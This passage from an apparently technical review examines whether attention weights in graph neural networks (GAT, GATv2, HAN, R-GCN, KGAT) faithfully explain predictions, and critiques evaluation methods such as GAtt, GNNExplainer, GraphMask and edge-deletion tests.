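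Knyazev and colleagues also calculated leave-one-out importance for the networks without attention, removing one node at a time. This measure ranked a green node above a non-green node in 99% of pairs, compared with 72% for the learned attention. The networks without attention therefore better showed which nodes matter for the task. The learned weights may still have been faithful, since a model that counts badly may be relying on the wrong nodes.

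### Deleting an edge

The consistency argument needs a second measure of importance, and for an edge the obvious one is how much the output changes when the edge is deleted. But deletion removes the messages in both directions and in every layer, and it changes the weights on the remaining edges. If a GAT node gives equal weight to itself and its neighbours, deleting its only neighbour raises its weight on itself from 0.5 to 1, while deleting one of 99 neighbours barely changes the remaining weights. In a graph convolutional network, an edge's weight is determined by how many edges its two nodes have, so the weight between nodes with four and nine edges rises from 0.167 to 0.192 if the first node loses a different edge.

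Deletion can also produce a graph unlike any in the training data. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, give the example of a model that detects cliques, which are groups of nodes that all have edges to one another. When edges were scored by deletion, an edge outside any clique scored highest. Removing it split the graph in two, and the model had been trained only on connected graphs.

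They then trained a graph convolutional network to distinguish graphs with cycles from graphs with cliques, and it reached 99% accuracy. For each graph, they measured the share of edges in these structures that an explanation method ranked at the top. Their deletion method removed all the edges of one node at a time.

| Method | Cycles | Cliques |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Deletion | 0.39 | 0.86 |
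| Sensitivity to small changes | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Comparison with other real graphs | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Faber and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only graphs that resemble the training data. Their clique example supports this recommendation more clearly than their results do. The sensitivity method deletes nothing, yet it did no better on cycles. The network may also have detected only cliques and predicted "cycle" whenever it found none, in which case it did not rely on the cycle's edges.

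Deleting an edge can produce a graph unlike those the model was trained on. This problem should be worse for molecules, where deleting a bond can leave something that is not a possible molecule, than for a large citation network, where deleting one link usually leaves papers with ordinary numbers of neighbours. If attention and edge deletion disagree about which edges matter, this is therefore weaker evidence against attention than the corresponding disagreement in text, unless the model was trained on graphs with missing edges. Setting one weight to zero in one layer and rescaling the others, as Serrano and Smith did for text, leaves the graph intact but tests only one use of the edge.

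### The text experiments on graphs

Nobody seems to have repeated Jain and Wallace's shuffling test or their adversarial search on a graph attention network. Shin and colleagues remark that research on explaining graph models has had no in-depth discussion like the one about text.

Hu and colleagues chose measures similar to those used for text. They added edges and nodes around a few selected nodes, then used versions of JSD and TVD to measure how much the attention weights and the outputs changed. On a network of photography products, the F1 of an ordinary GAT fell from 0.82 to 0.24. They consider such instability a failure of faithfulness. But they changed the graph rather than the weights directly, and the predictions changed too. If a model computes a different answer in a different way, faithful weights should also change. Their JSD can't be compared with the values for text because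 it also divides by the number of edges, which makes it a few millionths at most.

Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze (2023), in *Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models*, did intervene on the weights. Their network estimates how a vehicle has moved by matching points between two laser scans, and its last-layer attention weights determine how much each matched pair counts. They removed categories of points with high attention, such as poles or pavements, or set the last-layer weights for those categories to zero. The more a removal changed the distribution of attention, the more the model's error changed. This suggests that the weights mattered, as expected, since they feed directly into the final calculation. However, Panagiotaki and colleagues did not remove low-attention categories one at a time, so the experiment can't show that high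 weights identify the categories that matter most.

A proper repetition of these tests on graphs would have to report results by number of neighbours. A node with one neighbour has two weights, one for the neighbour and one for itself, so the only possible shuffle swaps them. Where the weights are almost uniform, shuffling them will hardly change the output, however much the model depends on the node's neighbours. In a homophilous graph, an adversarial search may succeed simply because the neighbours are interchangeable.

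## Tests of attention weights in message-passing networks

Graph researchers have mostly tested attention weights as a baseline, a simple method that a new explanation method should beat. GNNExplainer, from 2019, gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent to find a small set of edges that still leads the model to its original prediction. PGExplainer, from 2020, trains a second network to produce the numbers for many predictions at once. Shin and colleagues report that both papers compared their method with GAT's attention, averaging the weights over layers to get one score per edge.

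This average is a poor use of the weights. It gives an edge the same score for every target, whether the target is at the end of the edge or two steps away. It also includes weights that can't affect the prediction. The last layer of a GAT updates every node, but the prediction for one target depends only on the target's own update in that layer. For an edge between two other nodes in a two-layer model, half of the average comes from a last-layer weight that had no effect on the target.

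### Following each edge to the target

Shin and colleagues proposed GAtt, which scores the edges separately for each target. It uses the computation tree, which shows everything that goes into one prediction. The target is at the root. Below it are the nodes whose vectors it averages in the last layer, including the target itself, and below each of those are the nodes whose vectors that node averages in the layer before. The same edge can appear several times in the tree. GAtt multiplies the edge's weight at each appearance by the weights along the rest of the path to the root, then adds up the results.

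For an edge that carries a message from node i to node j, the score for target v in a model with L layers is

φ_v(i→j) = Σ_m P_m(v, j) α_ji⁽ᵐ⁾, with m running from 1 to L

P_m = A_L A_{L−1} ⋯ A_{m+1}, with P_L the identity matrix

Here α_ji⁽ᵐ⁾ is the weight that node j gives to node i in layer m, and A_m is the matrix of all weights in that layer. The entry P_m(v, j) sums the values of all paths from j to the target through the later layers, where a path's value is the product of the weights along it. Rollout multiplies weights in the same way but assigns the results to input tokens instead of edges.

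In Shin and colleagues' example, a two-layer GAT makes a prediction for node 27. The edge from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last. The first-layer message contributes to the prediction only through node 27's last-layer weight on itself, which is also 0.25, so the edge's score is 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475. The table compares this edge with the edge from node 70 to node 40, which is one step further from node 27. The weights for that second edge are invented.

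| Edge | Weight in layer 1 | Weight in layer 2 | Average | GAtt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 → 27 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.475 |
| 70 → 40 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

The average ranks the distant edge first. GAtt excludes that edge's second-layer weight, which never reaches node 27, and reduces its first-layer weight to a quarter.

GAtt describes the averaging steps correctly, but like rollout it leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply. Its scores, including those for edges from a node to itself, always add up to the number of layers, because each layer distributes a total of 1. A high score therefore means that an edge has a large share of the averaging, even if the averaging made no difference to the prediction.

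The scores also overlap. The message from node 40 to node 27 in the last layer contains what node 40 received from node 70. Deleting the edge 40 → 27 therefore cuts off node 70 too, and also deleting 70 → 40 would take away nothing more, although the two scores add up to 0.70. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for graph convolutional networks. If such a network has more than one layer, its output is not a linear function of the edges, even for graphs very close to the original, so edge scores that simply add up will miss part of the effect. The paper fits a function with separate terms for neighbours one step away, two steps away and so on, and reports that it was up to a thousand times more faithful than earlier methods. However, the paper measures faithfulness as the squared gap between predicted and observed changes,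 which its own method minimises.

### Does GAtt predict the effect of changing the weights?

To test GAtt, Shin and colleagues chose 100 target nodes per dataset and changed the attention on one edge at a time. They recorded the drop in the probability of the predicted class, then correlated these drops with the edge scores. The table gives the Pearson correlations for two-layer models. The first four datasets are citation networks, and the last three are small networks of university web pages where linked pages mostly belong to different classes.

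| Dataset | GAT: GAtt | GAT: average | GATv2: GAtt | GATv2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Citeseer | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Pubmed | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Cornell | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Texas | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Wisconsin | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

For GAT, the improvement over averaging is large everywhere, but it does not always extend to the ranking of edges. On ogbn-arxiv, Kendall's τ was only 0.20, so GAtt found a few edges with large effects but put most of the others in nearly arbitrary order. More heads also weakened the correlation in some models. In the three-layer GAT on Pubmed, it fell from 0.85 with one head to 0.60 with eight.

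GAtt predicted very little of the change in confidence for GATv2. Shin and colleagues also tested two versions of SuperGAT, which scores neighbours partly or wholly by dot products, and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.17 on Cora. Of the four kinds of attention they tested, only the 2018 form gave a strong correlation. Their general claim that attention-based graph networks are "indeed highly explainable" is much broader than these results support, although they report the weaker results in an appendix and leave the influence of the attention design to future work.

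They put more emphasis on another measure, whether the changed attention led to a different predicted class. They used the AUROC for this, which is the probability that an edge that changes the class has a higher score than one that doesn't. Random scores should give about 0.5. On Cora, GAtt reached 0.98 for GAT and 0.96 for GATv2, compared with 0.73 and 0.62 for averaging. But in some of these tests very few edges can have changed the class. For the two-layer GATv2 on Pubmed, random scores gave an AUROC of 0.13. Even if only ten edges had changed the class, the AUROC for random scores would rarely have fallen outside 0.32 to 0.68. GAtt's AUROC of 0.997 on the same model may therefore depend on a handful of cases.

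It is also unclear how much of GAtt's success comes from the learned weights. Edges near the target appear more often in the tree and pass through fewer averaging steps, so they should matter more whatever the weights are. Shin and colleagues tried a simpler score that adds up an edge's weights wherever it appears in the tree, without multiplying along the paths. Averaged over seven measures on Cora, the two-layer GAT scored 0.78 with GAtt, 0.76 with the simpler sum and 0.05 with the layer average. Multiplying helped more with three layers, where GAtt scored 0.76 and the simpler sum 0.66. They did not run GAtt's formula with uniform weights, a test that would show how well an edge's position alone predicts its effect.

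Position doesn't guarantee a high correlation, though, because GAT does better than GATv2 with the same computation trees. Shin and colleagues think this is because GAT's ranking of neighbours doesn't depend on the target, which makes the weights more predictable. The difference could also come from how they changed the attention.

### What setting a score to zero does

They set the edge's attention score to zero before the softmax, wherever the edge appears in the tree. They chose this over deleting the edge because deletion changes all the other weights, and over zeroing the edge's weight after the softmax because the weights would then no longer sum to one.

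But a score of zero does not mean zero attention. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing in the model. It does change the result of the test. Suppose that a target averages four nodes with equal scores, including itself, and the test sets one neighbour's score to zero:

| All four scores | Weight before | Weight after |
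|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

The three cases have the same weights, the same heatmap and the same prediction. Yet the test nearly removes the edge in one case, leaves its weight unchanged in another and almost triples it in the third. The other weights change too, so the method still has the side effect that Shin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

This could explain part of the gap between the models. In GAT, LeakyReLU is the last step before the softmax and shrinks negative scores, typically to a fifth of their size. A score of −2 would become −0.4, and the weight in the example would rise only to 0.33. GATv2 applies LeakyReLU earlier, so its final scores can be strongly negative. Shin and colleagues don't report the signs of the scores, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

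When scores are positive, the test's design also produces some agreement with the attention weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Setting the highest score to zero lowers its weight by 0.45, and doing the same to the middle score lowers its weight by 0.14. The lowest score is already zero, so nothing changes. The test therefore makes its largest changes where the weights are largest, and it can't detect any effect for the third edge, even if that edge carries a long vector that strongly affects the output. It measures the prediction's sensitivity to the attention scores more than each edge's contribution.

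A score of minus infinity would make the weight exactly zero, and the other weights would again sum to one. In a GAT, doing this in every layer would remove all messages along the edge in that direction. The problems with deleting edges would return, but the change would at least mean the same thing for every edge and model.

### Removing attended objects from laser scans

Panagiotaki and colleagues set attention weights to zero in SEM-GAT, their network for estimating a vehicle's movement. They ranked the categories of objects in eleven recorded drives by average attention per point. Poles or pavements ranked first in every drive except the one on a motorway, where fences did. Buildings ranked lower. They attribute this to the density of points on buildings, which makes it hard for the network to pick out the important parts.

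They took the link between changes in attention and changes in error as proof that attention weights indicate importance. But the change in the distribution of attention depends on the removed category's share of the total, while they ranked categories by average attention per point. A large category can hold a lot of attention even if each of its points has a small weight. For example, removing three randomly chosen categories changed the distribution more than removing any one of the three top-ranked categories.

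These top three showed no clear order in how much each removal mattered. Panagiotaki and colleagues expected this because the averages were close, such as 0.55 for poles and 0.53 for pavements in the first drive. The experiment therefore supports the total attention on a group of points better than it supports the ranking a reader would see. Panagiotaki and colleagues also ignored the sign of the change in error, so their combined measure doesn't distinguish removals that worsened the estimate from removals that improved it.

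### Explanations planted in artificial graphs

Another kind of test uses artificial graphs in which the designers know which edges determine the label. Shin and colleagues used two such benchmarks:

- **BA-Shapes** consists of a random graph with 300 nodes and 80 attached "houses" of five nodes each. The model decides whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house or outside the houses. The correct explanation is the edges of the house.
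- **Infection** is a random graph with a few infected nodes. The model predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected one, up to a limit. The correct explanation is the path between them, and the test covers only nodes with a single shortest path.

The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the correct edges from the others in three-layer GATs. Saliency is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, GraphMask learns which edges each layer does not need, and FastDnX explains a simpler model trained to imitate the original.

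| Method | BA-Shapes | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.959 | 0.998 |
| Average attention | 0.798 | 0.879 |
| Saliency | 0.956 | 0.824 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.623 | 0.947 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.891 | 0.927 |
| PGExplainer | 0.829 | 0.717 |
| GraphMask | 0.532 | 0.686 |
| FastDnX | 0.992 | 0.657 |
| Random scores | 0.498 | 0.481 |

Even average attention beat several methods built to explain models, including PGExplainer on Infection. GAtt ranked first on Infection and second on BA-Shapes. For 10,000 nodes of ogbn-arxiv, GAtt took about 15 minutes, compared with four minutes for saliency and more than eight hours for GNNExplainer.

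BA-Shapes is the easier benchmark for GAtt. Every edge of a house is close to every node in it, while a three-layer model also uses many edges outside the house. Because GAtt gives nearby edges more chances to collect weight, it could do well even if the attention weights were uninformative. On Infection, closeness alone isn't enough to identify which of a node's edges leads to the infected node, so the result there is better evidence that the attention weights helped.

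Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that the planted explanation may not be what the model uses. This could happen in BA-Shapes, where Shin and colleagues gave the model each node's number of edges as input. Leaving aside links to the rest of the graph, the top of a house has two neighbours with three edges each, while a bottom node has only one such neighbour. A model could therefore recognise the top from its own two edges. A faithful explanation would highlight those two, and the benchmark would count the other four edges of the house as missed.

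The Infection task is harder to solve in an unintended way, because a healthy node has to receive information from the infected one. But the path between them is only part of the reason for the answer. A node is two steps from an infection only if none of its direct neighbours is infected, so a model that answers "two" may also rely on the edges to its healthy neighbours. An explanation that included those edges would score lower.

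High scores on these benchmarks show that GAtt can recover the edges that determine the label, which is useful for studying the data. They are weaker evidence about how the model makes its predictions, for the same reason that agreement with human highlights is weak evidence for text models.

### How reliable are the rival methods?

Calling attention a weak baseline assumes that the methods ranked above it explain the model better. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) analyzed GNNExplainer mathematically and found that it follows the sign of each edge's gradient. GNNExplainer keeps an edge if strengthening it always raises the predicted class's score and drops it if strengthening it always lowers that score, almost regardless of the size of the effect.

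They tested this on a task, also from Faber and colleagues' 2021 paper, in which a simple network decides whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. A mask that kept exactly the edges with clearly positive gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with GNNExplainer's mask, where 1 means that the two masks are proportional. On a four-layer model for Infection, the similarity was 0.85.

When red neighbours are in the majority, GNNExplainer gives edges to blue neighbours a score of zero, the same as edges to colourless nodes. He and colleagues recovered the blue edges by asking GNNExplainer to explain the opposite answer. An attention network would have to give the blue neighbours weight in order to count them, so a heatmap would misleadingly show them as if they supported the answer "red". The two methods can disagree about an edge without either being wrong about what it measures,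 because GNNExplainer mostly records which answer an edge supports, not how strongly, and attention weights have only a size.

Gradient magnitudes are a stronger alternative to attention weights, as saliency's result on BA-Shapes suggests, but they don't work for every model. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) removed the 10% of edges with the largest gradients and compared the effect with that of removing random edges. On a scale where zero means no better than random, three models averaged between 24 and 31 across the datasets, and the others averaged 14 or less.

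### Retraining on the highlighted edges

Removing edges from the input of a trained model can create graphs unlike any in its training data. Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues (2024), in *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*, avoided this by training a new network on only the highest-scoring edges and another on only the lowest-scoring ones, then testing both on the full graphs. If the explanation is good, the first network should classify well with few edges, while the second should need many.

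They treat only success as informative. If a network learns to classify from the remaining edges, those edges must contain evidence about the label. If it fails, the edges may lack that evidence, but the cause could also be the training or the difference between the reduced training graphs and the complete test graphs.

Rezaei and colleagues ran the test on five datasets with two kinds of network, the graph convolutional network and GIN, which adds up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. GNNExplainer did about as well as random scores in most cases. On a dataset where each graph contains either a five-node ring or a house shape, PGExplainer found the relevant shapes with the graph convolutional network but missed one of the two with GIN. When they added triangles as a third class, PGExplainer was no better than random even with the graph convolutional network. No method was best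 throughout, and they advise against using the test as a general benchmark.

Leftover nodes can also distort the results. When Rezaei and colleagues kept only a few edges of each molecule in the MUTAG dataset but all of its atoms, the new network was 65% accurate. When they also removed the atoms left without bonds, accuracy dropped to 17%. Much of the accuracy that seemed to come from the selected edges had come from the list of atoms.

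They did not test attention weights. Repeating their experiment with a GAT would show whether the heavily weighted edges are useful for the task, not whether the original model relied on them. One of their results shows the difference. They used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to select edges that explain GIN's predictions, then trained both GIN and a graph convolutional network on those edges. With 30% of the edges, the graph convolutional network learned the task much better than GIN did.

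## Typed edges, knowledge graphs and paths

The graphs in these tests mostly had one kind of edge. In a graph of films, by contrast, a film may have edges to its actors, its director and its year of release. A model can then attend to kinds of edge as well as to single neighbours. *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) introduced HAN, an early design of this sort with two levels of attention.

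### Attention over neighbours and over types

HAN relies on meta-paths, which are fixed sequences of types. The meta-path film–actor–film links two films that share an actor, and film–director–film links two films by the same director. For each meta-path Φ, HAN builds a separate graph of films and applies graph attention to it:

α_ij^Φ = exp(s_ij^Φ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik^Φ), with s_ij^Φ = σ(a_Φᵀ[h_i ‖ h_j])

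z_i^Φ = σ(Σ_j α_ij^Φ h_j)

Here j and k run over film i's neighbours along the meta-path and film i itself, and each meta-path has its own learned vector a_Φ. A second attention step then combines the meta-paths:

w_Φ = (1/n) Σ_i qᵀ tanh(W z_i^Φ + b)

β_Φ = exp(w_Φ) / Σ_Ψ exp(w_Ψ), with Ψ running over all meta-paths

z_i = Σ_Φ β_Φ z_i^Φ

where n is the number of nodes and q, W and b are learned. A linear classifier turns z_i into class scores.

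Because w_Φ is an average over all nodes, β_Φ is a single number for the whole dataset. It can't show which meta-path mattered for a particular film. Suppose that the classifier would give one film the raw scores in the third column for the class "action" if it used only one meta-path at a time (the numbers are invented):

| Meta-path | Weight β_Φ | Raw score from this meta-path alone | Contribution |
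|---|---|---|---|
| Shared actor | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Shared director | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Shared year | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The meta-path with the largest weight contributes least. This could happen if shared actors predict genre well for most other films, but this film shares actors with as many comedies as action films, so the vectors of those films largely cancel in the average.

Weights from different meta-paths are hard to compare, because each meta-path has its own softmax and a film can have far more neighbours along one than along another. Multiplying α by β puts the weights on one scale, but the product is not an exact share of the result, because there is a nonlinear function between the two steps.

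A meta-path also leaves out the nodes between its endpoints. *Are we really making much progress?* (Lv, Ding and colleagues, 2021) describes HAN as linking two films if at least one path of the right type connects them, and using only the two endpoints. Its weights therefore can't show which actors two films share, or how many.

Models that work on the original relations have a similar structure. Both families first combine information within one kind of relation and then across kinds, according to *HiSE* (2026), which proposes a separate explanation method for typed graph models.

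### Matrices that undo a weight

The relational graph convolutional network, or R-GCN, has no attention but gives every relation r its own matrix:

h_i′ = σ(W₀h_i + Σ_r Σ_j (1/c_ir) W_r h_j), with j running over the neighbours of i through relation r

where c_ir is a normalising constant. If a model of this kind also multiplies each relation's messages by a fixed attention weight β_r, its output depends only on the product β_r W_r. Take two relations with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the first matrix by 4 and dividing the second by 4 allows the two weights to change places, and the new model gives exactly the same output for every possible graph. A chart of relation weights would show the opposite ranking.

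This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights, which preserve the prediction for one text at a time. In such a model, a relation's weight is meaningful only when multiplied by the transformation that follows. HAN avoids this problem because its matrices are specific to node types, not meta-paths. If the weights vary from node to node, rescaling the matrices usually can't reproduce the output exactly, but a matrix can still shrink a message with a large weight or enlarge one with a small weight.

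### Ablations of typed attention

Wang, Ji and colleagues tested each level of HAN's attention by replacing its weights with uniform ones. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores, with the largest of four training sets.

| Dataset | Uniform over neighbours | Uniform over meta-paths | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM (papers) | 88.5 | 90.2 | 90.6 |
| DBLP (authors) | 91.8 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
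| IMDB (films) | 52.7 | 51.6 | 54.4 |

Learned weights over meta-paths added 0.5 to 2.8 points here. Across all datasets, training sizes and two versions of F1, the version with uniform weights scored higher in 3 of 24 comparisons.

They attribute the small gain on DBLP to one meta-path, which links authors through the conferences that published their papers and is much more important than the others. But they had also used conferences to label each author's research area, so a large weight on this meta-path makes sense for the task. It doesn't show how much the trained model depended on the meta-path. Their neighbour-level example has the same limit. For one data-mining paper, the largest weight fell on the paper itself and the next two on other data-mining papers, while papers from other fields received little.

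Lv and colleagues questioned whether typed attention was needed. They reran twelve typed models, using the original code where they could, and found that earlier comparisons had put the plain GAT at a disadvantage. HAN's evaluation, for instance, had given GAT only one meta-path graph at a time. When Lv and colleagues gave GAT the whole ACM graph and ignored the types, it reached a macro-F1 of 92.1, compared with 90.9 for HAN.

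On one benchmark, GAT matched or beat most of the typed models, but a typed graph transformer scored 63.0 on IMDB, compared with 58.9 for GAT. R-GCN also beat GAT in macro-F1 on a sample of the knowledge graph Freebase with 36 edge types, scoring 46.8 to GAT's 40.7, while HAN scored 21.3. R-GCN uses no attention, and its advantage disappeared on micro-F1, which counts every node equally.

Lv and colleagues also built a simple typed model by adding a learned vector for the edge type to GAT's attention score. Removing that vector lowered macro-F1 on IMDB from 63.5 to 63.0, well within the variation between runs, and barely affected link prediction on a music site or film recommendation. They suggest that the nodes' features may already reveal the types, or that this form of attention may be too weak to combine the two. If the features do reveal the types, a model could treat actors and directors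 very differently without an explicit weight on either relation. Yang, Yan and colleagues observe that typed models inherited attention from untyped ones and that few studies have checked whether it is effective in typed models.

### GraphMask and hindsight bias

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, brought the dispute about text to graph models for language. They cited Jain and Wallace's doubts about attention and proposed GraphMask, which learns which messages a trained model can do without. Instead of deleting a message m_ij, GraphMask replaces it with a baseline vector b:

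m̃_ij = z_ij m_ij + (1 − z_ij) b

where z_ij is 1 for a message that stays and 0 for one that goes. Each layer has one learned baseline. The reason for using it is that a model trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when most of them disappear, even if it needed them only to keep their number normal. With a baseline, the number of messages doesn't change.

A small network sets each z_ij using the vectors of the two nodes and the message between them. This network is trained on many graphs to keep as few messages as possible while the output of the model under study stays within a set tolerance. That model's parameters remain fixed.

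Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested the method on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges leading to a central node. The model has to decide whether edges of one given colour outnumber those of another. Their one-layer R-GCN always answered correctly, which it can do only by counting both colours, so a faithful explanation has to include every edge of those two colours and no others. Faber and colleagues' objection that a model may not use the planted explanation therefore hardly applies here.

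| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, shared across graphs | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges that can go without changing the answer, and the information bottleneck adds noise to messages.

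Suppose a graph has four red edges and two blue ones, and the question is whether red is more frequent. A search that is given the answer, yes, can keep one red edge and discard the other five, because one red edge and no blue ones also gives yes. But the model counted all six edges to reach its answer, so the search has found only one of the six relevant edges, for a recall of 16.7% and an F1 of 28.6%. For a graph where the answer is no, the search can discard every edge. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias.

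The shared version avoids this because its small network selects which edges to keep before the counts are known. The selection can't depend on whether red has the higher count, so it has to include edges of both colours.

Wiegreffe and Pinter made much the same complaint about adversarial weights fitted to one text at a time. The remedy is also similar, since a shared mask and a trained adversary both have to work for many inputs with one set of parameters. The complaint also applies to GNNExplainer, which fits its mask separately to each prediction, and this weakens the case for rejecting attention because it disagrees with GNNExplainer.

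The small shared network can still produce an unfaithful mask. In the upper layers of a deep model, the nodes' vectors may already contain the answer, and the network could use that answer to discard edges that mattered. GraphMask also did badly in Shin and colleagues' tests with planted explanations.

#### A model that answers questions

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then applied GraphMask to a three-layer R-GCN that answers questions using several documents. The nodes in the R-GCN's graph are mentions of people, places and other entities. The edges link mentions with the same wording, mentions in the same document, mentions that a separate program judged to refer to the same thing, and all remaining pairs. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%.

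The methods disagreed about which layer mattered:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution, GNNExplainer | 4.3% | 11.9% | 83.8% |
| Share of attribution, Integrated Gradients | 11.3% | 33.0% | 55.7% |
| Share of attribution, GraphMask | 51.6% | 28.8% | 19.6% |
| Accuracy without the layer's edges | 33.1% | 41.6% | 52.0% |

Removing the first layer's edges reduced accuracy the most, to 33.1%, which favours GraphMask. However, removing every message that GraphMask had kept in all three layers left accuracy at 45.2%. Removing one layer's edges should not lose more information than that, so part of the fall to 33.1% probably came from disrupting the model.

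The importance of an edge type also depended on the layer. Edges between otherwise unrelated mentions supplied most of the messages that GraphMask kept in the first layer and none in the other two. Edges between mentions of the same thing mattered mainly when the mentions were worded differently. The mentions have matching wording in 32.4% of these edges in the dataset, but in only 2.3% of those GraphMask kept. An earlier ablation had found that this edge type made little difference overall. A single weight per edge type would hide these differences by layer and wording.

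### Gates that scale messages

Another of their models uses a graph of grammatical relations between words to identify who did what to whom in a sentence. It multiplies each message by a learned gate between 0 and 1. The gates are not attention weights, because they need not sum to one, but they are applied at the same point in the computation, and a reader might take a small gate to mean that a message had little effect.

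Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation (0.07) below the mean (0.16). This removed 42% of the edges and lowered F1 by 16.1%. With the better of two versions of the model, GraphMask kept only 4% of the messages and lowered F1 by 0.62%. They concluded that the gates scale messages instead of filtering out the irrelevant ones.

This is plausible, because a long message vector can make up for a small gate just as it can for a small attention weight. But the comparison with GraphMask is uneven, because GraphMask trained both its selection and its baseline to preserve the output. The paper also does not report the effect of removing a random 42% of the edges. The result shows that messages with small gates can matter, but not whether messages with large gates matter more on average.

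### Explaining recommendations by paths

Online shops and streaming services can use explanations from typed graphs to show customers why they recommend an item. Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Explainable Recommendation*, list transparency, trust and persuasiveness among the aims of such explanations. However, persuading customers is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *KGAT*, joined a graph of users and the items they had chosen to a knowledge graph, which stores facts such as "Hugh Jackman, actor of, *Logan*". For a fact that links node h to node t by relation r, KGAT computes

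s_hrt = (W_r e_t)ᵀ tanh(W_r e_h + e_r)

where e_h, e_t and e_r are learned vectors. A softmax over all of h's edges turns these scores into weights, and h receives the weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. The relation's matrix affects only the score, so it can't undo the weight afterwards, as a relation-specific message could.

They demonstrated the explanations on one randomly chosen user and one book, *The Last Colony*. The path with the highest attention ran from the user to *Old Man's War*, then to its author John Scalzi, and on to *The Last Colony*, so the explanation was that the user had chosen another book by the same author. They considered another path, through the book's original language, English, too general to explain anything. They did not remove either path to see whether the recommendation changed.

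The formulas give further reasons for caution. The weight of an edge depends only on its two nodes and its relation. On the path through Scalzi, only the first step depends on this user, and the other two have the same weights for everyone. The final score is

ŷ(u, i) = Σ_l e_u⁽ˡ⁾ · e_i⁽ˡ⁾, with l running from 0 to the number of layers

and its first term, for l = 0, compares the starting vectors of the user and the item before any attention step. A recommendation could therefore owe much of its score to a direct match that no path shows. This is a realistic possibility, since Lv and colleagues found that pretrained starting vectors, which KGAT took from an older recommendation method, greatly improved performance.

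Learned weights also made only a modest difference to KGAT's recommendations. In a one-layer version, replacing them with uniform weights lowered recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear in the top 20 recommendations, from 0.139 to 0.138 for books and from 0.069 to 0.066 for local businesses. For music, recall fell by 1% from 0.083.

In *Faithfully Explainable Recommendation via Neural Logic Reasoning*, Zhu, Xian and colleagues (2021) scored KGAT's paths for what they call faithfulness. For 50 users, they compared the kinds of path in the explanations with the kinds that led to the users' earlier purchases. On the mobile phone data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.53 for KGAT and 0.47 for their own method, where lower is better. Twenty people who ranked the explanations by the same criterion also preferred the new method. But this criterion measures agreement with the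 customer's past purchases, not with the model's computation, so a program that picked typical paths from the purchase history without using the recommender could score very well.

### Counterfactual tests of paths

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is Not the Only Choice*, compared attention over paths with weights from interventions. Their recommender represents each path by the average of its nodes' vectors and uses attention to combine the paths with the user's purchase history. They tried two ways of altering a path. One adds a small vector γ to the path's representation and minimises

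‖γ‖² + 0.1‖γ‖₁ + 5 max(0, 0.5 − Δs)

where ‖γ‖₁ is the sum of γ's absolute components and Δs is the resulting drop in the recommendation score. The drop becomes the path's weight. The other method trains an agent to swap nodes on the paths for similar nodes of the same type, with a reward for lowering the score by few swaps.

They repeated the training ten times and tracked 100 paths. All the counterfactual weights varied little between runs, compared with only 16% of the attention weights. The loss may explain part of this stability. Once Δs reaches 0.5, a larger drop brings no benefit and requires a larger γ, so every path that the method can easily disturb should end up with a weight close to 0.5. Such weights can separate sensitive paths from insensitive ones, but they can't rank the sensitive ones. The instability of attention matters to a shop that wants its explanations to stay the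 same from month to month. As with random seeds in text models, though, it doesn't prove that any single set of weights is unfaithful.

Li and colleagues also added an irrelevant path, such as one from a distant user, to a set of 15. Attention failed to separate it from the others, while the counterfactual method did better. This counts against attention only if the recommender ignored the added path, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a path may share features with the real ones.

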